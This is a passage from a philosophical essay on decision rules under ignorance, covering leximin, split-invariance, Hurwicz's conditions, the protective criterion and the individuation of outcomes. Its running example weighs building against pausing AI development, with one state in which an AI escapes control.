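| Protective criterion | Equal | Equal | 3 higher | Transitivity |

Gustafsson concludes that we should reject split-invariance, since the other four conditions are all plausible. That conclusion depends on what we would lose by rejecting each of the others instead.

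### Giving up strong dominance

A rule that gives up strong dominance to keep split-invariance may have to ignore nearly everything about an option. The economist Leonid Hurwicz showed this in a series of discussion papers in 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version with four conditions. First, the ranking must be transitive and must count every option as at least as good as itself. Second, an option that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall, and one that is better in every state must be better overall. Third, it must not matter which states have which outcomes. Fourth, the ranking must satisfy coarse-graining invariance, the version of split-invariance for merging states.

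Any rule that meets these conditions ranks two options equally whenever they have the same worst and best outcomes. Let m be the worst outcome and M the best, and suppose there are three states. Compare the options (m, m, M) and (M, M, m). In each option, the first two states have the same outcome, so we can merge them, which leaves (m, M) and (M, m). These differ only in which state has which outcome, so they are equally good. Rearranging (M, M, m) gives (m, M, M), which must therefore be exactly as good as (m, m, M). Any option (m, x, M) with x between m and M is at least as good as (m, m, M) and no better than (m, M, M), so it is exactly as good as both.

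By the same reasoning, if there are a hundred states, an option that leads to extinction in 99 of them and a very good future in one is exactly as good as an option that leads to extinction in one and a very good future in 99. Strong dominance directly contradicts Hurwicz's conditions, because (m, M, M) dominates (m, m, M). The blog post makes this point, which its author and Gustafsson seem to have reached separately.

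Build and Pause both have 0 as their worst outcome, but the best outcome is 2 for Build and 3 for Pause. Every rule that meets Hurwicz's conditions therefore ranks Pause at least as high as Build, however the states are split. Maximin ties them. The Hurwicz criterion, which scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst utilities, ranks Pause higher if the best case has any weight. But that higher ranking is a strange reason for a cautious chooser to pause, since it depends entirely on the very good future that Pause offers in U. If both options also led to a very good future in N, each would range from 0 to 3, and every such rule would tie them.

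Ben Larbi and colleagues prove a similar result for choosers who have no list of states. They use two conditions. First, if the best options in a large collection are still available in a smaller one, they must be the best there too. Second, if every possible outcome of one option is at least as good as every possible outcome of another, the first option must remain at least as good after we add the same possible outcome to both. Under these conditions, again, only the worst and best outcomes matter. Set-based leximin violates the second condition, so the result doesn't apply to it. A rule that satisfies both, which they call Minmax, compares worst outcomes and then breaks ties by best outcomes. It would rank Pause above Build under every division of the states, but it would rank outcomes of 0, 1, 3 and outcomes of 0, 2, 3 equally.

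The blogger admires Hurwicz's approach but now finds its focus on extreme cases too restrictive. A commenter on the post argues that if you refuse to assign probabilities to the possibilities, you have no principled way to decide how much the cases in between should count. That seems to explain why Hurwicz's conditions are so restrictive.

One could defend maximin by denying that strong dominance holds under ignorance. An advantage in a single state might not matter, since that state could be extremely unlikely for all the chooser knows. But Gustafsson's condition covers only states that the chooser considers possible, and he argues that both forms of dominance rest on the thought that a chooser should prefer an option with no disadvantage and at least one advantage. Someone who rejects this can at most justify indifference between Build and Careless Build, not set-based leximin's preference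 for Careless Build. Even indifference is a flaw, because a rule meant for cautious people should favour safeguards that prevent extinction in one state and have no disadvantage in the others.

### Giving up expansion consistency or symmetry

Savage's minimax-regret rule violates expansion consistency. An option's regret in a state is how far its utility falls short of the best available option's utility in that state, and the rule favours the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose A gives 4 and 0 in two states, and B gives 0 and 3. A's largest regret is 3 and B's is 4, so A ranks higher. Now add an option C that gives 0 and 6. A's largest regret rises to 6 and B's stays at 4, so B now ranks above A, although neither has changed. Gustafsson notes that this rule also violates strong dominance, so giving up expansion consistency does not avoid the faults of maximin.

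A modified leximin can violate only expansion consistency. It merges all states that are duplicates for the options in the table, then applies leximin. F1 and F2 become F again, and Pause ranks above Build. But suppose the table also includes a foolish option that leads to extinction in U, F1 and N and to a poor future in F2, so its list is 0, 0, 0, 1. F1 and F2 are no longer duplicates, so the rule keeps them separate and ranks Build first. Nobody would choose the foolish option, yet adding it changes the recommendation from pausing to building. The modified rule therefore avoids depending on how someone describes the states, but its ranking depends on which bad options someone includes, which is also arbitrary.

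Rejecting pairwise state symmetry would stop the proof at its first step. This condition is somewhat suspect because being indifferent between (2, 1) and (1, 2) looks like treating the two states as equally probable. Gustafsson replies that maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion all satisfy symmetry, and nobody thinks they are versions of the Laplace rule. A chooser may act as if the states were equally probable in Situation Three without doing so in every situation.

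The reply shows that symmetry doesn't imply the Laplace rule. It leaves open whether ignorance justifies applying symmetry to S1 and S2 and then again to S1 and S2″. Someone could accept symmetry only for states that divide the possibilities in some natural way, which would allow it for S1 and S2 but not for S1 and S2″. But a chooser who can identify the natural division has already solved the problem of splitting, and could use leximin with that division.

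### Giving up split-invariance

Gustafsson recommends keeping the four other conditions and accepting that rankings depend on how we list the states. Sinn gives further support, using an argument from Howard Raiffa. An urn contains white and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player names a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colours match. Many people would pay less to play this game than they would if they knew the urn was half white and half black.

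Raiffa suggests letting a coin decide which colour to name. The chance of winning is then exactly one half whatever the urn contains, so the game with the coin is as good as one with the half-and-half urn. A player who is indifferent between betting on white and betting on black usually says that the coin makes no difference. If so, the unknown urn must be worth as much as the half-and-half urn, and the player was mistaken to offer less for it. Sinn's argument with lottery tickets extends this reasoning to any list of states.

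Raiffa's version has the same limit as Sinn's because it starts from a given list. Suppose the black balls are either striped or dotted, and the player has no preference among betting on white, striped or dotted. Choosing by a fair three-way lottery would make a bet on white worth a one-third chance of $100 instead of one-half.

Gustafsson accepts that the theorem doesn't make the dependence on splitting harmless. If the division of states is arbitrary, so is any ranking that depends on it. Someone who gives up split-invariance therefore needs a non-arbitrary way to divide the states, and Gustafsson suggests one without claiming that it works. Violating split-invariance differs from the other drawbacks because it would do no harm if there were good reasons for using one particular table. Violating strong dominance, for example, is a fault in the rule itself, which no choice of table can remove.

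### The protective criterion

The protective criterion satisfies both split-invariance and strong dominance. To compare two options, it leaves out every state in which they do equally well and compares their worst outcomes in the remaining states. Fortemps and Pirlot call it DiscriMin and credit it to Barberà and Jackson and, independently, to Brewka's work in logic.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice under Uncertainty*, illustrate it with comparisons like these:

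| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Y | 30 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Z | 30 | 10 | 70 | 10 |

X and Y differ only in States 2 and 4. X's worst outcome there is 50 and Y's is 40, so the protective criterion ranks X above Y. X and Z differ in States 2, 3 and 4, and the worst outcome of each there is 10, so the protective criterion ranks neither above the other. But leximin ranks X above Z, because the outcome 10 occurs in one state under X and in two under Z.

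The protective criterion is split-invariant because a duplicate state repeats a pair of outcomes already in the comparison, so it cannot change either option's worst outcome. It satisfies strong dominance because an option that dominates another is better in every state where the two differ, so its worst outcome in those states is better too.

Behringer proposed an equivalent rule in 1977 that makes the idea clearer. Fortemps and Pirlot explain it with people who receive shares of some goods. A new distribution is better if it helps somebody and everyone it hurts still ends up better off than that person was before. Behringer says those who lose have no reason for regret, because somebody else was worse off under the old distribution than they are now. With states in place of people, Pause would rank above Build if, in some state, Build's outcome were worse than Pause's and also worse than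 every outcome of Pause in the states where Pause does worse than Build.

The price is transitivity. Fortemps and Pirlot show this with three options, using numbers between 0 and 1:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Options a and b differ in both states and each has a worst outcome of 0.4, so they tie. Options b and c tie for the same reason. But a and c differ only in State 1, where a gives 0.8 and c gives 0.5, so a is better than c. If the ties meant the options were equally good, a would have to be as good as c.

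Because of these ties, someone who holds a and is happy to swap tied options could exchange a for b and then b for c, ending up with an option that is worse than a in State 1 and no better in State 2. Fortemps and Pirlot note, however, that the strict preferences are transitive, so someone who swapped only for strictly preferred options could never return to one they had given up.

A defender can also deny that the tied options are equally good and say that the criterion leaves them unranked. Transitivity then holds, but the ranking is incomplete, and pairwise state symmetry fails in the form that requires the two options to be equally good. Gustafsson considers and rejects this reply. When two options differ only in which of two equally uncertain states has which outcome, every advantage of one has an exact counterpart in the other, so it is hard to see what could make them incomparable.

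Taken alone, Situation Three supports Gustafsson, since 2, 1 and 1, 2 look exactly balanced. Situation Four, which compares 2, 1, 1 with 1, 2, 2, is less clear. Whether the advantages balance there depends on how S1 compares with S2′ and S2″ together, which the chooser doesn't know. Anyone who accepts split-invariance must regard the two situations as the same choice, so they could reply that Situation Three looks balanced only because its table has two columns. This makes accepting incompleteness more reasonable than it first appears, at least for someone who already thinks the number of columns has no meaning.

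### Leximin rankings that survive every split

The protective criterion ranks one option strictly above another if and only if leximin does so under every division of the states into duplicates. The proof extends the earlier argument about counting worst outcomes.

Take two options x and y and a finite table of states. Let D be the set of states in which one option is better than the other. If D is empty, the options are equally good under both rules, however we divide the states. Otherwise, let p be x's worst outcome in D and q be y's. States outside D add the same entries to both leximin lists, so only the entries from D affect the leximin ranking.

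Suppose p is better than q, so that the protective criterion ranks x higher. Neither option has an outcome worse than q in D. No matter how we divide the states, y has q at least once in D, and x never does. So q is the lowest level at which the counts differ, and leximin ranks x higher because x has fewer entries there. If q is better than p, both rules rank y higher by the same argument.

In the remaining case, p and q are equally good, so the protective criterion ranks neither option higher. Some state i in D gives x the outcome p. The options differ in i, and y has no outcome in D worse than p, so y's outcome in i is better than p. In the same way, some state j in D gives y an outcome as bad as p and gives x something better. Dividing i into enough duplicates gives x more entries at this level than y, and leximin then ranks y higher. Dividing j into enough duplicates instead makes leximin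 rank x higher. So neither option ranks higher under every division, which completes the proof.

X and Z in the table above are an example of this last case. Leximin ranks X higher when there are four states. Dividing State 3 into three duplicates gives X three entries of 10 and Z only two, and Z then ranks higher. Splitting states cannot reverse the ranking of X above Y, because in the states where they differ, Y always has at least one 40 and X has nothing below 50.

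The result also holds if we assign probabilities to the states instead of dividing them. Consider a chooser who minimizes the probability of the worst outcome, breaks ties by minimizing the probability of the next-worst, and so on. The protective criterion ranks x above y exactly when this chooser would prefer x under every assignment of nonzero probabilities to the states. The proof is the same, with probabilities in place of numbers of duplicates. The criterion therefore arguably represents ignorance better than leximin does, since learning which states are more likely could not overturn its strict preferences for such a chooser. However, it often gives no ranking in the cases where the chooser most wants one.

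Build and Pause differ in U and F, and each has 0 as its worst outcome in those two states, so the protective criterion prefers neither. It ranks both above Careless Build, because Build is better in F, Pause is better in U, and each is equal to Careless Build in every other state. Leximin ranks Pause above Build in the original table, but some ways of splitting the states change this ranking, so defending it requires a reason to count U and F as one state each.

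The tie in U and F also depends on scoring both extinctions as 0. If extinction after a failed pause were even slightly less bad than the other, Pause would rank higher under the protective criterion. It would also rank higher under leximin, no matter how the states are divided.

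## When two outcomes count as the same

The Build/Pause table scores both extinctions as 0, which treats them as equally bad, though they could be equally bad without being the same outcome. It may also be that neither is worse than the other but they aren't equally bad, because nobody can rank them. In ordinary speech, "there's nothing to choose between them" can mean that they are the same outcome, that they are equally bad, or that nobody can rank them, but these have different consequences under leximin.

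### Identical, equally good and unranked outcomes

Two outcomes are identical if they are one outcome under two descriptions. They are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and unranked if neither is. Identical outcomes are always equally good, but different outcomes can be equally good too. For example, someone may value a free lunch exactly as much as a cinema ticket.

It is easy to mistake unranked outcomes for equally good ones. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson discusses a person comparing a career in law with one as a clarinettist. It seems reasonable for this person not to judge either career to be at least as good as the other. One way to test whether the careers are equally good is to improve one slightly. If they were equally good, law with an extra £100 a year would be better than the clarinet, but someone torn between the two careers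 would probably still be torn.

An example shows how this affects leximin. Omar wants to go to a concert and can enter one of two ticket schemes at work. One scheme awards a standing ticket by a fair draw. In the other, the manager gives a seat to a favourite.

| | S1: the draw would go against Omar; the manager would favour him | S2: the draw would go his way; the manager would favour someone else |
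|---|---|---|
| Draw | No ticket, through bad luck | Standing ticket |
| Manager | Seat | No ticket, through favouritism |

Omar prefers a seat to a standing ticket, and either of these to no ticket. The ranking of the schemes then depends on how he compares the two ways of missing out. The last column below shows the effect of dividing S2 by whether the manager would favour a cousin or a friend.

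| Omar's view of missing out | Ranked higher with two states | Ranked higher with S2 divided |
|---|---|---|
| Both ways are equally bad | Manager | Draw |
| Favouritism is worse | Draw | Draw |
| Bad luck is worse | Manager | Manager |
| He cannot rank them | Neither | Neither |

The first row applies whether the two ways of missing out are one outcome or two equally bad ones. Maskin's definition of a decision rule similarly requires that if two options have equally good outcomes in every state, the rule must choose both or neither. So for any rule with a consistent ranking, two states can be duplicates even if their outcomes are not identical. Losing to the manager's cousin and losing to the manager's friend are different events, but if Omar minds them equally, the two halves of S2 count as duplicates.

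Whether two outcomes count as the same matters for set-based leximin, which lists each distinct outcome once. Suppose one option could lead to both ways of missing out, and another only to missing out through bad luck. If the rule gives the first option two bad entries and the second only one, it can prefer the second even when the two are equally good in every state. Whether outcomes count as the same also matters to anyone who distinguishes states by whether some option has different outcomes in them.

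### Why unranked outcomes are not a tie

Leximin moves to the next place on the lists only when the outcomes at the current place are equally good. It is tempting to move on when they are unranked too, but this can produce a cycle. Imagine three courses of study that lead to one of the careers if a scholarship falls through, and to something better, scored 1, 2 or 3, if it doesn't:

| | No scholarship | Scholarship |
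|---|---|---|
| Course A | Law with an extra £100 a year | 1 |
| Course B | Clarinet | 2 |
| Course C | Law | 3 |

The worst outcomes of A and B are unranked. If we treat that as a tie and move on to the next-worst outcomes, B beats A by 2 to 1. By the same reasoning, C beats B by 3 to 2. But A beats C on their worst outcomes, because law with the extra £100 is better than law without it. Each course would then rank below another. To avoid this, leximin has to leave A and B unranked, and B and C as well, while ranking A above C.

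Gustafsson notes that some philosophers take the torn person's preferences in such cases to be indeterminate, not incomplete. On one version of this view, there are several ways to settle how the careers compare, and nothing about the person singles one out. Each way of settling it gives a leximin ranking without a cycle. If the clarinet ranks above both versions of the law career, B comes first, and if both versions rank above the clarinet, A does. A ranks above C either way, so the person could rely on that comparison.

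### Ties and the number of states

Dividing S2 changes the ranking only if Omar thinks both ways of missing out are equally bad. Otherwise, the number of states in which he misses out doesn't matter.

Maskin's weakened form of split-invariance, which leximin satisfies, applies only when no outcome of one option is exactly as good as any outcome of another.

To see what the property excludes, consider a rule that Maskin constructs for a chooser who distinguishes only three levels of outcome, here 0, 1 and 2. It agrees with leximin except in choices like this one:

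| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leximin ranks Safe higher because 1 is better than 0. Maskin's rule ranks Gamble higher, although it satisfies all the other conditions he uses to single out leximin. But S2 and S3 are duplicates. If we delete one, Gamble becomes 0, 2 and Safe becomes 1, 1, and the rule now ranks Safe higher. No outcome of Gamble is exactly as good as any outcome of Safe, so the weakened property rules out this change. In other words, the number of good states must not outweigh a worse worst outcome. The Laplace rule violates the property for the same reason, as in the comparison of 8, 2 with 1, 7.

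The property is more restrictive than leximin requires. If Omar thinks favouritism is worse, and we add a state in which both schemes give him a standing ticket, the options share an outcome and Maskin's condition no longer applies. Leximin still ranks Draw higher under every split, because the worst outcomes differ.

Applying leximin therefore requires knowing whether two outcomes are exactly or only roughly as bad as each other, because even a very small difference in value can reverse the ranking. Let missing out through bad luck be worth 0 and missing out through favouritism be worth −0.1. Draw then ranks above Manager, as it would at −0.01 or −0.0001. At exactly 0 the worst outcomes tie, and with two states Manager ranks higher because a seat is better than a standing ticket. Leximin thus violates a continuity condition that Maskin takes from Milnor, under which an option that is best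 at every step of a converging sequence like this one must also be best at the limit.

### Two tests for telling outcomes apart

One test, from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), treats two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. Gustafsson proposes a variation, in which two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

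The tests agree in most everyday cases. If the organisers can draw Omar's name from a red hat or a blue one, it is hard to see how a rational person could care which, so missing out is the same outcome with either hat. But Omar could reasonably resent missing out through favouritism more than missing out through bad luck, so both tests count these as two outcomes. They are still distinct even if Omar, also reasonably, doesn't mind how he lost, because the tests depend on what a rational person may prefer, whatever Omar himself prefers.

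The tests disagree if rationality can require someone to leave two outcomes unranked:

| Attitudes that rationality allows | Broome's test | Gustafsson's test |
|---|---|---|
| Only indifference | Same | Same |
| A preference for at least one of the outcomes | Distinct | Distinct |
| Only leaving them unranked | Same | Distinct |

Gustafsson gives the last row as the main advantage of his version. In the careers example, if a rational person had to leave law and the clarinet unranked, with or without the extra £100, Broome's test would count the clarinet as the same outcome as each of the two law careers. Those two careers would then have to be one outcome, although one is plainly better. Rationality may never forbid a preference between careers, in which case the problem doesn't arise. Gustafsson's test is safer because it works either way.

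Neither test determines how leximin should rank distinct outcomes. If two outcomes are the same, they are equally good, and leximin ranks them as tied. If they are distinct, one may be better, or they may be equally good or unranked. So showing that missing out through favouritism is a distinct outcome does not show that it is worse.

Broome also says that we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but must be indifferent between them when no difference justifies a preference. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, treats this indifference requirement as a separate remedy from the test for identity, while Broome regards the two as essentially one condition. For leximin Broome is right, since both produce the same ties. For set-based leximin the two can give different results, because two distinct but equally good outcomes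 may take two entries.

### If any description is allowed

The tests address an old worry about decision theory, that fine enough descriptions of outcomes can make any pattern of choice look consistent. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. The cycle disappears if we divide staying at home into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice then ranks staying home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and staying home as a coward.

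That seems a fair account of Maurice. But Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that dividing outcomes in the same way can also make preferences transitive when nobody would call them rational. Herb is an investor whose only aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of certain shares when certain others are on offer. We can divide Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and put the first at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom, which removes the cycle. This works for any cycle, so if it were always allowed, transitivity would no longer rule out any preferences.

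Leximin has a similar problem. It recommends that Hansson's traveller take the umbrella, because soaked clothes are worse than a heavy suitcase. If the traveller leaves the umbrella at home, we could describe the bad outcome as "soaked clothes after boldly travelling light", rank it above a heavy suitcase, and say that the traveller followed leximin. With enough freedom to describe and rank outcomes, we could make any choice consistent with the rule.

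Broome's own reply is to distinguish outcomes only by differences that it is rational to care about. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home if one really is cowardly, since that would make it a worse outcome. Herb has no comparable reason. This reply creates a problem for the view, associated with David Hume, that preferences can be irrational only by being inconsistent with each other, never on their own. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome concludes that a Humean who accepts consistency requirements must either give up the view or let people have any pattern of practical preferences.

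Filipović objects that it is often unclear what counts as a justifier. Suppose Maurice prefers the mountains to staying at home for another reason. At home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to go and see them. Whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish two outcomes depends on whether it makes staying at home worse, and that is hard to settle without already knowing whether Maurice's preference is reasonable. If feeling silly is enough, Herb's hatred of certain pairings might be too.

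In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier tried to defend the Humean position. Once the outcomes are redescribed, transitivity requires Maurice to prefer one of them, staying at home when the alternative was Rome, to going mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, Rome is not the only alternative to staying at home. But Dreier thinks Maurice can imagine the comparison and know which he would prefer. If he lacks the required preference, his original choices really were intransitive. Transitivity therefore still rules out some preferences without anyone having to tell Maurice what to care about.

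Mamou argues that this test can involve the wrong preference. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but she does so because going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She has no special feelings about staying at home instead of climbing, so she may well lack the preference that Dreier would ask Maurice about. In her case we should divide going to Rome, rather than staying at home, into two outcomes. Mamou acknowledges that Dreier could ask about every such hypothetical pair, but the chooser would then have a great many to check. Filipović's objection seems more serious, since Herb could sincerely have all the hypothetical preferences that his redescribed ranking requires, and he would then count as rational under the test.

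Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives another reason to doubt that people have such detailed preferences. We explain an ordinary choice by saying that someone wanted coffee. The outcomes in decision theory are more specific, such as having coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for one's flatmate. Thoma argues that it is often implausible to credit people with attitudes to outcomes this detailed, even when they choose for good reasons. If so, describing outcomes finely would leave some of them unranked, and leximin would then leave more options unranked.

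Philip Pettit's answer starts from the properties that make people want an outcome. In Mamou's account of Pettit's *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991), a trip to the cinema might be both an evening out, which John wants, and a disappointment to his mother, which he doesn't want. Decision theory takes John's attitude to the whole outcome as given, so we need our everyday understanding of motives to say which outcomes are the same. Other philosophers have drawn a test from Pettit that treats outcomes as distinct if they differ in a property the chooser desires or wants to avoid. Herb passes this test too, if being on offer beside Volkswagen is a property he wants to avoid.

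Mamou leaves the problem to a theory other than decision theory. Decision theorists assume that the description of a choice already includes everything the chooser cares about, then check whether the preferences are consistent. Maurice can say that cowardice matters or that it doesn't, but he can't switch between the two descriptions to escape criticism. This stops people from changing the description after the fact. But Filipović points out that Herb really cares which shares are offered together, so his full description would include that.

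Of these replies, only Broome's can exclude someone who sincerely has Herb's feelings, and it relies on a view about what is worth caring about. Filipović thinks any limit that goes beyond the chooser's own interests will need such a view, and suggests giving up fine descriptions and accepting that transitivity doesn't hold in every kind of choice. Schwarz would keep the standard rule of maximizing expected utility and limit the utility function instead. The equivalent for leximin would allow fine descriptions but restrict how people may rank the outcomes. That seems the most natural approach for leximin, which uses only the ranking, but someone still has to justify the restrictions.

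### Redescription after the fact

A more recent criticism concerns what a redescription achieves even when it is reasonable. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine several well-known cases. One is a thought experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, which people often present as a draw from an urn with 100 numbered balls. The prizes are in millions of francs:

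| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the two choices differ only in what balls 12–100 pay, and within each choice both options pay the same on those balls. Defenders of the theory reply that the zero on ball 11 is a different outcome in each choice. Someone who draws ball 11 in the first choice has given up a certain fortune and will regret it, whereas in the second they would probably have won nothing anyway.

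Baccelli and Mongin call this redescription incomplete. A person prone to regret would also regret taking the safe option if one of the first ten balls came up, since they would have missed 500 million. Once we add that regret, it is no longer obvious which option is better. Baccelli and Mongin also call the defence trivial, because it makes the two choices so different that the principle no longer applies to them, without showing that the principle supports what Allais chose. The defence also ignores existing formal theories of regret. When they use those theories to fill in the details, they can either keep the principle or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

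Redescribing outcomes in this way changes leximin's rankings less easily than those of expected utility theory. Leximin ranks the safe option higher in the first choice and the safer option higher in the second, however we divide the states. Calling the first zero "0 with regret" makes a bad outcome worse and changes neither ranking. To reconcile leximin with Allais's choices, we would have to reorder the outcomes, for example by ranking 100 million with regret below receiving nothing. So finding a difference between two outcomes helps a leximin user only if the difference affects their order.

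Among the cases Baccelli and Mongin examine, redescription works best for Daniel Ellsberg's paradox about bets with unknown odds. They suggest this may be because the defence revises the states as well as the outcomes. They recommend revising the decision problem as a whole, which makes sense for leximin too, since its ranking depends on both states and outcomes.

### When people disagree about value

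Reasonable people disagree about whether favouritism makes missing out worse. Both tests handle this disagreement easily when the only question is whether the outcomes are the same. If it is reasonable to think favouritism worse, a rational person may prefer to miss out through bad luck, so the outcomes are distinct. But someone who believes that only the concert matters could deny that this preference is rational, and would then count the outcomes as the same. The tests depend on whether a rational person could think favouritism worse, rather than on whether it is worse. People can agree on this more often, but it doesn't settle which outcome is worse, which leximin needs for its ranking.

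This may not be a problem for a single chooser like Omar, who can use his own ranking of the outcomes, but a group has no single ranking. Suppose half of a staff committee thinks favouritism is worse and the other half thinks both ways of missing out are equally bad. In Omar's table, leximin ranks Draw higher for the first half and Manager higher for the second. The members agree on the states and on every other outcome, and none of them need be irrational. The tests cannot settle the disagreement, since both halves can accept that the outcomes are distinct.

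The committee could still act on any comparison that holds on every member's ranking. If the two schemes swapped prizes, so that the draw offered the seat, Draw would rank higher for everyone in the two-state table. No split of the states would change that ranking for members who think favouritism is worse, but dividing S1 in two would reverse it for members who think both ways of missing out are equally bad.

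## Proposals for a non-arbitrary partition

A chooser who has decided how to rank the outcomes must still divide up the states before applying leximin. Some proposals for a non-arbitrary partition derive it from the options and outcomes, while others rely on evidence or prior agreement.

### Distinctions that matter to the available options

The simplest proposal is to use the coarsest partition that still determines the outcome of each option. Two possibilities belong to the same state if and only if every available option has the same outcome in both. This partition leaves out distinctions based on football teams or life on Mars, and it merges F1 and F2 back into one state.

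But the number of states now depends on which options are available. Suppose someone proposes a third option, Inspect, which combines the pause with permanent inspections. These are so intrusive that they leave a poor future even where they work. Inspectors can enter a company's data centres but not a government's, so Inspect prevents extinction in F1 and fails in F2:

| | U: the chooser's AI would escape control | F1: a pause would fail because of a company | F2: a pause would fail because of a government | N: neither danger is real | From worst to best |
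|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Inspect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Pause | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 2, 3 |

When Inspect is not an option, F1 and F2 are one state and Pause ranks above Build. Adding Inspect splits that state in two, and Build then ranks first, Inspect second and Pause last. The new option reverses the order of Pause and Build even though a chooser who follows leximin would never pick Inspect.

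People might sincerely propose Inspect, unlike the absurd extra option that had a similar effect earlier. They might also propose it only to get Build chosen. A supporter of pausing could respond by proposing a version of Build whose safeguards work against only some kinds of escape. That would split U and put Pause above Build again.

### Distinctions that matter to any possible option

Gustafsson suggests a principle that avoids this reversal. It treats two states as distinct if and only if some possible option, available or not, has different outcomes in them. Inspect was possible before anyone proposed it, so F1 and F2 were already distinct, and proposing it does not change the partition.

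Gustafsson concedes that this would probably make the number of states very large, because almost any split of a state would make a difference to some possible option. Suppose someone builds while holding a £10 bet that there is life on Mars. The outcome is better if there is life there than if there isn't, since a rational person may prefer to win. So F has to be divided into a state with life on Mars and a state without it, and divided again for any other question on which someone could bet.

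Many of these splits do not affect the ranking. Whether there is life on Mars, for example, is an open question in U, F and N. If ten independent yes-or-no questions of this kind divide each of the three states into 1,024, every outcome appears 1,024 times as often in each list, and Pause still ranks above Build. The ranking can change when a question arises in only one state. Which rival would cause the extinction and how it got its chips are questions that arise only in F, while how the chooser's AI would escape arises only in U. The ranking therefore depends on whether U or F has more variations, and nobody knows how to count them.

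Even an exact count might be a poor guide to action. Schwarz used the example of the thousand black ravens to criticise this principle, which favours betting against black.

The word "possible" also needs a limit, because if every assignment of outcomes to possibilities counts as a possible option, every split counts as a real distinction. Limiting possible options to acts that somebody could perform requires specifying which acts those are.

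### Complete possible worlds

Another way to end disputes about splitting is to use the finest partition of the possibilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* treats a set of states as a partition of the possibilities at some level of grain, and the finest has one cell for each possibility. If the analyst used that partition, nobody could object that the possibilities had been grouped to suit a conclusion.

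A complete possible world includes the chooser's decision, so it can't serve as a state. The finest usable states leave only that decision open and specify what would happen under each option. There are probably infinitely many such states, which is why Schwarz doubts that Gustafsson's principle is coherent.

If U and F each contain infinitely many of these states, the lists for Build and Pause both begin with infinitely many 0s. Leximin never reaches the outcomes above 0, so it ranks the two options equally. For the same reason, it treats an option that kills everyone in every state as equal to one that kills everyone in only half of them.

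We could instead compare the sizes of the infinite sets, but if U, F and N all contain equally many states, the ranking depends only on which outcomes occur. Careless Build, which leads to extinction in F as well as in U, has as many 0s as Build. But Build has infinitely many 1s and Careless Build has none. If the option with fewer states at the lowest level where they differ ranks higher, Careless Build ranks above Build. So does an option that leads to extinction everywhere. This can't happen in a finite table, because the lists have the same length and an option with fewer bad outcomes must have more good ones.

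The protective criterion still ranks Build above Careless Build, but it doesn't rank Build against Pause. To rank those two by counting worlds, we would need to assign each set of worlds a measure, with half the worlds getting half the total. If the measures add up to 1, they behave exactly like probabilities.

### One state for every function from options to outcomes

Some economists construct the states from the options and outcomes, so that nobody has to list them separately. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, use this method to model people who discover options or outcomes they had never thought of. A state is a function that assigns one outcome to each option. With two options and two outcomes, x and y, there are four states:

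| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | x | x | y | y |
| Option 2 | x | y | x | y |

An advantage of this method is that its states are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, with no duplicates, because any two different functions assign different outcomes to at least one option. The table also excludes irrelevant details.

However, leximin then ranks all the options equally. Suppose there are *k* outcomes and *m* options. Each option can have any of the *k* outcomes, so there are *k*ᵐ states. If we fix one option's outcome, the other *m* − 1 options can each still have any of the *k* outcomes, so the first option has that outcome in *k*ᵐ⁻¹ states. This is true for every option and outcome, so every option's list contains each outcome exactly *k*ᵐ⁻¹ times, and all the lists are identical.

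Any rule that uses only an option's list of outcomes, such as maximin or the Laplace rule, gives the same tie. The proof uses no facts about AI or anything else that might favour one option.

With two options and the outcomes 0, 1 and 2, there are nine states:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pause | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

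Both lists are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Now suppose the chooser decides that state 7, in which building leads to a good future and pausing to extinction, is impossible. Deleting it removes a 2 from Build's list and a 0 from Pause's:

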